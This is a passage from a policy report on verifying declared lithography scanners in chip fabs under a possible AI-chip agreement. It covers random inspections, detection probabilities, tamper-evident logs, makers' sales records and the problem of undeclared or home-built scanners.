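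Random visits at short notice can also detect borrowing without a coordinated round of inspections, as the IAEA accepts for fuel fabrication plants. An owner who learns of a visit to B a day ahead cannot move a scanner there from A in time, so inspectors will find an empty bay if they visit the plant that lacks the machine. Borrowing then protects the owner no better than leaving the bay at B empty.

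This works only if inspectors sometimes return to a fab they have recently visited. If every fab gets exactly one visit a year, the owner can start dismantling the machine at A as soon as the inspectors leave, and hope that they come to B late in the year. If A stays in the draw, the owner can't count on a safe period after the visit.

Crated machines and loose parts are easier to borrow than working scanners. A crated scanner needs no utilities or calibration, so trucks could take it to a neighbouring site within days. Inspectors could put a numbered seal on the crate and record where they saw it. Within a single fab, staff might move a light source from one machine to another between test exposures, or swap a nameplate in minutes. Inspectors should therefore record the serial numbers of all the selected machines and their main modules before testing any of them.

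### Misuse that ends before inspectors arrive

An owner can also break an agreement without moving anything. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a cap on the number of chips made and a ban on unauthorised designs as examples of rules that fab inspections might check. A fab could violate either rule quickly. According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, a scanner can load, expose and unload up to 275 wafers an hour, so it could print one layer on 1,000 wafers in under four hours.

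Inspectors would be unlikely to see this happen, so they would have to look for traces such as unfinished wafers, an unfamiliar reticle (the template that carries the pattern for one layer) or a gap in the records. With λ random visits a year and traces that last T years, the chance of arriving in time is 1 − exp(−λT), by the earlier formula.

If traces last 30 days, a 90% chance of catching them takes about 28 visits a year to each fab, or 5,600 for the 200 fabs in the reference fleet. That is nearly twice the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide each year. If tamper-evident logs preserved the traces for a year, the same chance would take about 2.3 visits a year to each fab, or 460 in all. The table gives the visits needed each year for all 200 fabs, calculated for this report with the same formula.

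| Traces last | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2,330 | 7,230 | 24,000 |
| 30 days | 540 | 1,690 | 5,600 |
| 90 days | 180 | 560 | 1,870 |
| 1 year | 45 | 140 | 460 |

If each visit took two inspectors two days, 5,600 visits would require 22,400 person-days of inspection and 460 would require 1,840. The IAEA's model agreement counts 300 person-days as a person-year of inspection, so the totals are about 75 person-years and six person-years. Both figures leave out travel and assume that inspectors who arrive in time recognise the violation.

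If the logs are reliable, scheduled inspections would take fewer visits than random ones. One scheduled visit a year to each fab, or 200 visits in total, would always come before traces that last a year had disappeared. But an owner who knows the date has until then to work out how to alter the log. As a compromise, inspectors could visit each fab on one random day in every half-year. Consecutive visits would never be more than a year apart, so inspectors would always come in time, and the owner could not predict the day. This would take 400 visits a year, fewer than the 460 needed for a 90% chance of arriving in time with completely random dates.

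The 30-day case describes a short burst of misuse. A secret programme that ran all year would be visible throughout the year and for 30 days afterwards. One random visit a year would have about a 66% chance of falling in that period, and four a year would have about a 99% chance. By the earlier estimates, a programme that matched Huawei's target for 2026 would keep seven or eight immersion scanners busy month after month, so even infrequent inspections would threaten it.

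A fab that turned all 20 of its scanners to forbidden chips for a month could still produce about 30,000 wafers if its other equipment kept up. That is nearly three months of production at Huawei's target rate. If traces remained for 30 days afterward, four random visits a year would have only a 48% chance of catching the violation. The owner would also have to explain a missing month of normal production, which legitimate customers would probably notice before the inspectors did.

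Short notice matters because the physical evidence is small enough to remove quickly. Fabs carry wafers in boxes of 25, so 1,000 wafers fill 40 boxes, and one person can carry a reticle. With a day's warning, staff could remove all of them. With two hours' warning, they might still manage it unless cameras covered the exits. They could not remove entries from a tamper-evident log undetected, so an inspectorate that trusts the logs can give more notice.

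Some of the evidence would come from the plant's staff. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for checking claims about AI chip production, among other things. A large undeclared run would involve planners, process engineers and maintenance staff, and any of them could report it long after the wafers were gone.

### Checking the logs instead of the wafers

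Visits could be less intrusive if inspectors checked only that the monitoring equipment was intact. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors at data centres check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring, which would help to protect trade secrets. In a fab, inspectors could examine the seals and logging units on a few scanners without looking at any wafers.

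If an owner had tampered with the loggers on 5 of 20 scanners, inspectors who examined four at random would have about a 72% chance of choosing at least one of the five. With logs that preserve traces for a year, a 90% chance of detection would take about 640 random visits instead of 460. If the owner needed to tamper with only one logger, the chance of choosing it on a given visit would fall to 20%, and the number of visits needed would rise to about 2,300. In that case, it would be better to examine all 20 loggers on each visit, if each takes only a few minutes.

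The proposal also warns that such inspections are a long way off. The IAEA's model inspection agreement came more than a decade after the agency's founding, and Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War.

### What a fab would put in its mailbox

A fab could commit to its records in a mailbox, as the Westinghouse plant did, by making a daily entry that lists:

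- each scanner's serial number, location and status (running, under repair or crated);
- arrivals, departures and replaced modules;
- each scanner's exposure count at the end of the day;
- the wafers started, finished and scrapped, and where finished wafers went;
- the reticles in use, and the authorised design to which each belongs.

The content of the fab's daily entries would depend on the rule. A cap on the number of chips would require wafer counts, while a list of authorised designs would require reticle records as well. Commercial secrecy would be a strong objection to sending these entries to a foreign inspectorate every day. The fab could instead keep them on a sealed on-site computer that only visiting inspectors open.

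If a fab has 20 scanners that each make 4,000 exposures a day, and every wafer needs 80 exposures, it should finish about 1,000 wafers a day. If its entries for one day show 80,000 exposures but only 900 finished wafers, 8,000 exposures are unexplained, enough for 100 wafers a day or 3,000 a month. Test wafers and repeated exposures might account for part of the gap. Because the operator made the entries before the visit, staff could not change them to fit their explanation.

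An owner could avoid a mismatch by declaring forbidden wafers as authorised ones, so inspectors would need to check the wafers themselves. If wafers spend 60 days in the fab, about 60,000 are in process at any time, in 2,400 boxes. If a tenth of the boxes held forbidden chips, checking 22 boxes at random would give a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them. To confirm the design, inspectors would have to compare the pattern on the wafer with a reference, which customers would resist. The IAEA handles such conflicts through managed access, which lets a state protect commercially sensitive information as long as inspectors can still resolve their questions.

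The three conditions that make SNRIs work at a fuel plant would hold for scanners more easily than for wafers.

| Condition | Scanners | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Each item is on site on at least one possible inspection date | Yes, for years | Only if possible dates are closer together than the time a wafer spends in the fab |
| The operator commits to the declaration first | Yes, with a mailbox | Yes, with a mailbox |
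| The operator cannot change items after learning of the selection | Mostly, though staff could swap nameplates and modules | Only if inspectors secure the boxes quickly |

Like the fuel assemblies in *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations*, wafers leave the plant after a limited time. If inspectors make four random visits a year, a wafer that spends 60 days in the fab has a 48% chance of being there during at least one of them. Assemblies at Westinghouse often left within a week, so random visits would suit a fab better than they suited that plant. But wafers move through a fab automatically and continuously, and holding even 22 boxes in place while inspectors find them would interrupt production.

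### Calling in a chip, but not a scanner

Avellar and Grunewald propose calling in randomly chosen AI chips after export, which needs no inspection visit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would keep a registry of chips and their owners and draw serial numbers from it at random. Each selected owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. The short deadline would help expose chips that had left the country, because they would be hard to return in time. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation or an inspection.

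The burden on owners would be small because data centres already replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. BIS could also lend owners a spare chip while it examined the original. The burden on embassies would be larger, since they would need secure storage and staff who could spot a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective, but nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls.

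Random sampling is also more likely to catch diverted chips than missing scanners. If a company had diverted a tenth of its 10,000 chips, 22 random requests would have a 90% chance of including a diverted one. If ten scanners were missing from the reference fleet, 22 requests would have only about a 5% chance of including a missing one.

Owners could not move a scanner quickly enough to meet the deadline. Intel's EUV machine needed four cargo planes and months of work before it produced light again, so even an honest owner would fail the test. The cost would also be prohibitive. ASML says a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, 48 hours offline would cost nearly €6 million, and a real return trip would take far longer.

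Other proposals for chips rely on their electronics. In delay-based location verification, a chip uses a secret key to answer a message from a server at a known place, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 km away. Nvidia is developing a version of this method. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips. Scanners stay connected and powered nearly all the time, so the sealed key module suggested earlier could answer such messages. The replies would show only where the module is, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody could detach it from the scanner.

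Video could replace some visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which staff carry a camera through a site while a remote auditor directs them and asks them to hold up a code to show that the picture is live. A fab could do this at an hour's notice without admitting an outsider to the cleanroom, and the inspectorate could carry out many more checks than it could in person. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than physical inspection because an owner could stage the scene or generate a false feed with AI. Video would reveal an empty bay more reliably than a convincing dummy scanner.

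Inspectors could also send a fab a new pattern in the morning and require it to print the pattern on a named scanner, with the wafer due by courier at an embassy the next day. The wafer would show that the fab had a working scanner capable of printing that pattern, but not which scanner had printed it. A fab with 19 working scanners and one dummy could print the dummy's wafer on any of the others, so inspectors would have to request wafers from all 20 at once and set a deadline too short for the 19 to print the extra wafer. Such a deadline is probably impractical because a scanner exposes a wafer in seconds, so inspectors would probably still need someone in the cleanroom.

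## What can no sample of declared scanners reveal?

Every check described so far starts from a declared machine, so inspectors could check every machine on the list, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the list is complete. Detecting undeclared scanners takes other methods, which could also miss some.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. A declaration is correct if everything on it matches its description, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Sampling declared scanners tests only whether the declaration is correct.

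The IAEA long concentrated on declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme alongside its declared activities. According to an IAEA paper for its General Conference, the agency's Board of Governors repeatedly affirmed from 1992 that safeguards must provide assurance that states' declarations are both correct and complete. The agency's staff responded in December 1993 with Programme 93+2, a reform programme that also clarified the legal basis for no-notice inspections.

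The Board held that the 1972 model agreement already obliged the IAEA to check that states' declarations were complete, but inspectors lacked some of the means to do so. The IAEA could start using satellite images and environmental sampling under its existing authority. It needed new authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 supplied, to demand information about and access to a state's whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste.

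### What the Additional Protocol allows

States with a Protocol in force tell the IAEA much more. They report on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), on their imports of it and their ten-year plans for the fuel cycle.

Inspectors also get "complementary access", which IAEA's *Strengthening measures* says they may use to make sure there are no undeclared material and activities, to resolve inconsistencies in a state's information, and to confirm that a facility has been decommissioned. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the places covered include any building on a nuclear site, plants that make sensitive equipment, and other locations where inspectors want to take environmental samples.

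The rules on equipment would suit scanners best. An agreement could require states to report every scanner they make, import or export, and let inspectors into the factories that build them. Access to confirm decommissioning would help inspectors check on scanners that owners claim to have scrapped. Environmental sampling would help least, because scanners leave no trace as distinctive as the uranium particles that inspectors can collect on a cotton swipe. Inspectors looking for a secret fab would have to get into the right building and see the machines.

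The Protocol is also voluntary, and was in force in 141 states at the end of March 2023. Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 but stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A scanner agreement would work better if it made such access a condition of membership, since the states most worth checking might decline it if it were optional.

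### A list with forty scanners missing

Suppose that owners have declared 3,960 of 4,000 scanners, leaving out 1%, and that every declared scanner is genuine and in its place. Inspectors will find nothing false whether they check 823 of the declared scanners or all 3,960. In the sample-size formula, r is zero, so the chance of missing every false item is (1 − n/N)^0, which is 1 for any sample. By the earlier estimates, the 40 undeclared machines could print several times the wafers needed for Huawei's 2026 target.

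Inspectors can find some of these machines by walking the floor, reading the serial number on each machine they see and checking whether it is on the list. Stock auditors routinely check both from list to floor and from floor to list, and inspectors at the Westinghouse fuel plant did something similar.

The table compares the chance of finding at least one of the 40 undeclared scanners under each method, assuming that inspectors see the whole cleanroom and that the makers' records are complete.

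| Where the 40 undeclared scanners are | Any sample from the list | Walking the floor of 10 random fabs | Walking the floor of all 200 fabs | Matching the list with makers' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 40 declared fabs | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Twenty in each of two declared fabs | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| In a secret fab, bought from a known maker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
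| In a secret fab, built by an undeclared maker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The plan to check four machines in every fab already brings inspectors to all 200 sites. Reading the other nameplates during those visits would take perhaps an hour or two per fab, less work than any other addition to a sampling plan.

To find undeclared scanners, inspectors would have to see the storerooms and every bay, including those declared empty. An operator who would accept a visit to four named machines might refuse that. Inspectors should also count the machines, not just check their serial numbers, because an owner could put a declared scanner's serial number on an undeclared one, and both would then appear to be on the list.

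### Following machines through the makers' records

Inspectors can compare the declaration with the makers' sales records. Suppose these show that makers delivered 4,300 scanners to the countries in the agreement, and that owners later scrapped 240 and sold 60 to buyers elsewhere. That leaves 4,000, so a declaration of 3,960 would be 40 short. Inspectors should match serial numbers and not just totals, because an unrecorded import could cancel out a missing machine. They would then have to visit only the addresses of machines they couldn't match.

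The weak point is the scanners that have supposedly left the fleet. If owners claimed to have scrapped 280 scanners when they had scrapped only 240, the totals would agree, and only one scrapping record in seven would be false. Retirements on this scale are realistic, since the figures in Powers's article imply that roughly 260 of ASML's systems had gone out of use by the end of 2022.

Sampling becomes useful again here because false scrapping records appear on a list that inspectors can sample. If 40 of 280 records were false, a random sample of 16 would have at least a 90% chance of including one of them. Inspectors would need physical evidence to check, such as the dismantled frame and lens, so owners would have to keep these parts until inspectors released them.

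Resale is harder to follow. Banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and sellers on Alibaba's auction site sold old ASML lithography machines in China as recently as October 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Its sources also say that networks of intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. A maker will know the new address if it handles the resale itself, but otherwise it may learn of the sale only when someone asks for a spare part.

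Service records can fill some of these gaps. An immersion scanner that has missed two of its six-monthly services is idle, dismantled or being serviced by someone other than its maker. Inspectors could visit those machines first.

A bill now before the US Congress would end ASML's maintenance, software updates and spare parts for machines already installed in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, and the bill's critics warn that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy them. Even if nobody copied a machine, inspectors would have no new service records, so the last independent confirmation of each machine's location would grow older every month.

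### Did an EUV machine reach China?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, 19 June).

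That statement covers only what ASML shipped, so it would still be true if a customer in another country had passed a machine on. But according to Tom's Hardware, ASML also claims to know the location of every EUV tool it has ever built, which, if true, would rule out diversion by a customer too. The claim is plausible because EUV machines are few, enormous and dependent on ASML's engineers. Neither the news reports of Lutnick's concern nor ASML's denial included evidence that outsiders could check, so the public record doesn't settle the question.

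If China declared no EUV machines, inspectors would have nothing to sample there. They could do better by looking for every machine on ASML's register, mostly in fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Checking 300 machines would take about 75 person-days. If inspectors found them all and each passed a test exposure, that would settle the suspicion that China had a complete ASML machine. But other states would have to open their fabs to resolve a doubt about China, and they might see no reason to.

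The register would not show where scanner parts end up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese project had salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets. This is compatible with ASML's denial, because ASML need not have sold any of these parts to China. Parts from a scanner truthfully reported as scrapped could also be reused, which is a reason to track lenses and light sources by their own serial numbers.

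### Scanners from outside the known supply chain

Reports that China has an EUV prototype come from the same investigation. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers completed the machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not produced working chips. The government aimed to make chips on it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The account rests on anonymous sources, and Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions.

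Later signs also point to slow progress. Langdao Silex, a Chinese startup, has shown a light source with an output of about 15 watts and expects to need another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's machines passed 100 watts years ago. The startup did not switch on its source when it displayed it.

Chinese immersion machines are a nearer concern. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them and planned about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, citing one unnamed person, who also said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's (carried in The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, 2026). James (2026),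 in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130.

If the plan holds, about 25 of these scanners would exist by the end of 2027. Even if each did only half the work of an ASML machine, together they would do the work of about 12, more than the goal number of ten used for the reference fleet. Checking declarations against ASML's, Nikon's and Canon's records would reveal none of them.

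Inspectors would, however, see any home-built scanners on the floors of declared fabs. According to The Information, the first ones were to go to SMIC and two other leading Chinese chipmakers, whose fabs would surely be declared. Only a home-built scanner in a secret fab escapes both the floor check and the makers' records.

### Does sampling still deter?

A defender of sampling can reply that it doesn't need to find undeclared scanners to be useful. If inspectors would probably notice a scanner missing from a declared fab, a violator has to obtain one elsewhere and hide it along with a cleanroom, coater tracks, engineers and a supply of wafers. That costs more and takes longer than removing ten machines from existing fabs. The IAEA's clean record at declared sites is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it.

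The Shenzhen project shows how much work it can take to build a scanner in secret. Reuters describes a six-year government effort that involved thousands of engineers, with recruits working under false names, and had yet to produce a chip. But the secrecy largely worked. The prototype had been running for most of a year before Reuters revealed it, using information from people who knew about the project.

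The argument also limits how much sampling is worth doing. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting ten scanners missing from the declared fleet, while intelligence, records and whistleblowers give a 30% chance of detecting ten in a secret fab. A violator who cares only about being caught chooses the secret fab, and raising the 90% to 95% doesn't change that choice. Cutting the sample from 823 checks to 141 would lower the chance of detection in the declared fleet to 30%. Inspectors shouldn't cut quite that far, because a secret fab costs more and a violator facing equal risks would divert declared scanners instead. But they would do better to put some of the effort into walking floors and matching records.

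The deterrent's strength depends on the violator. A company or country that relies on ASML, Nikon or Canon can't easily replace the scanners that inspectors are watching, so the declared fleet is most of what it has. A state with its own scanner factory can build a secret fleet without touching the declared one, and each year of higher output makes that cheaper. Building a secret fleet of EUV machines this way is probably still some years off. Doing so with immersion machines could be possible by 2028 if Aishengna meets its plan and its machines work well, neither of which is certain.

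The best remedy is to treat scanner factories as the Additional Protocol treats plants that make sensitive nuclear equipment. The state would declare them, and inspectors would count the scanners leaving each factory and record their serial numbers. This would cover only scanners built after the agreement took effect. For earlier ones, inspectors would have to reconstruct the number from the factory's purchases of lenses and light sources. Those records belong to the state being inspected.
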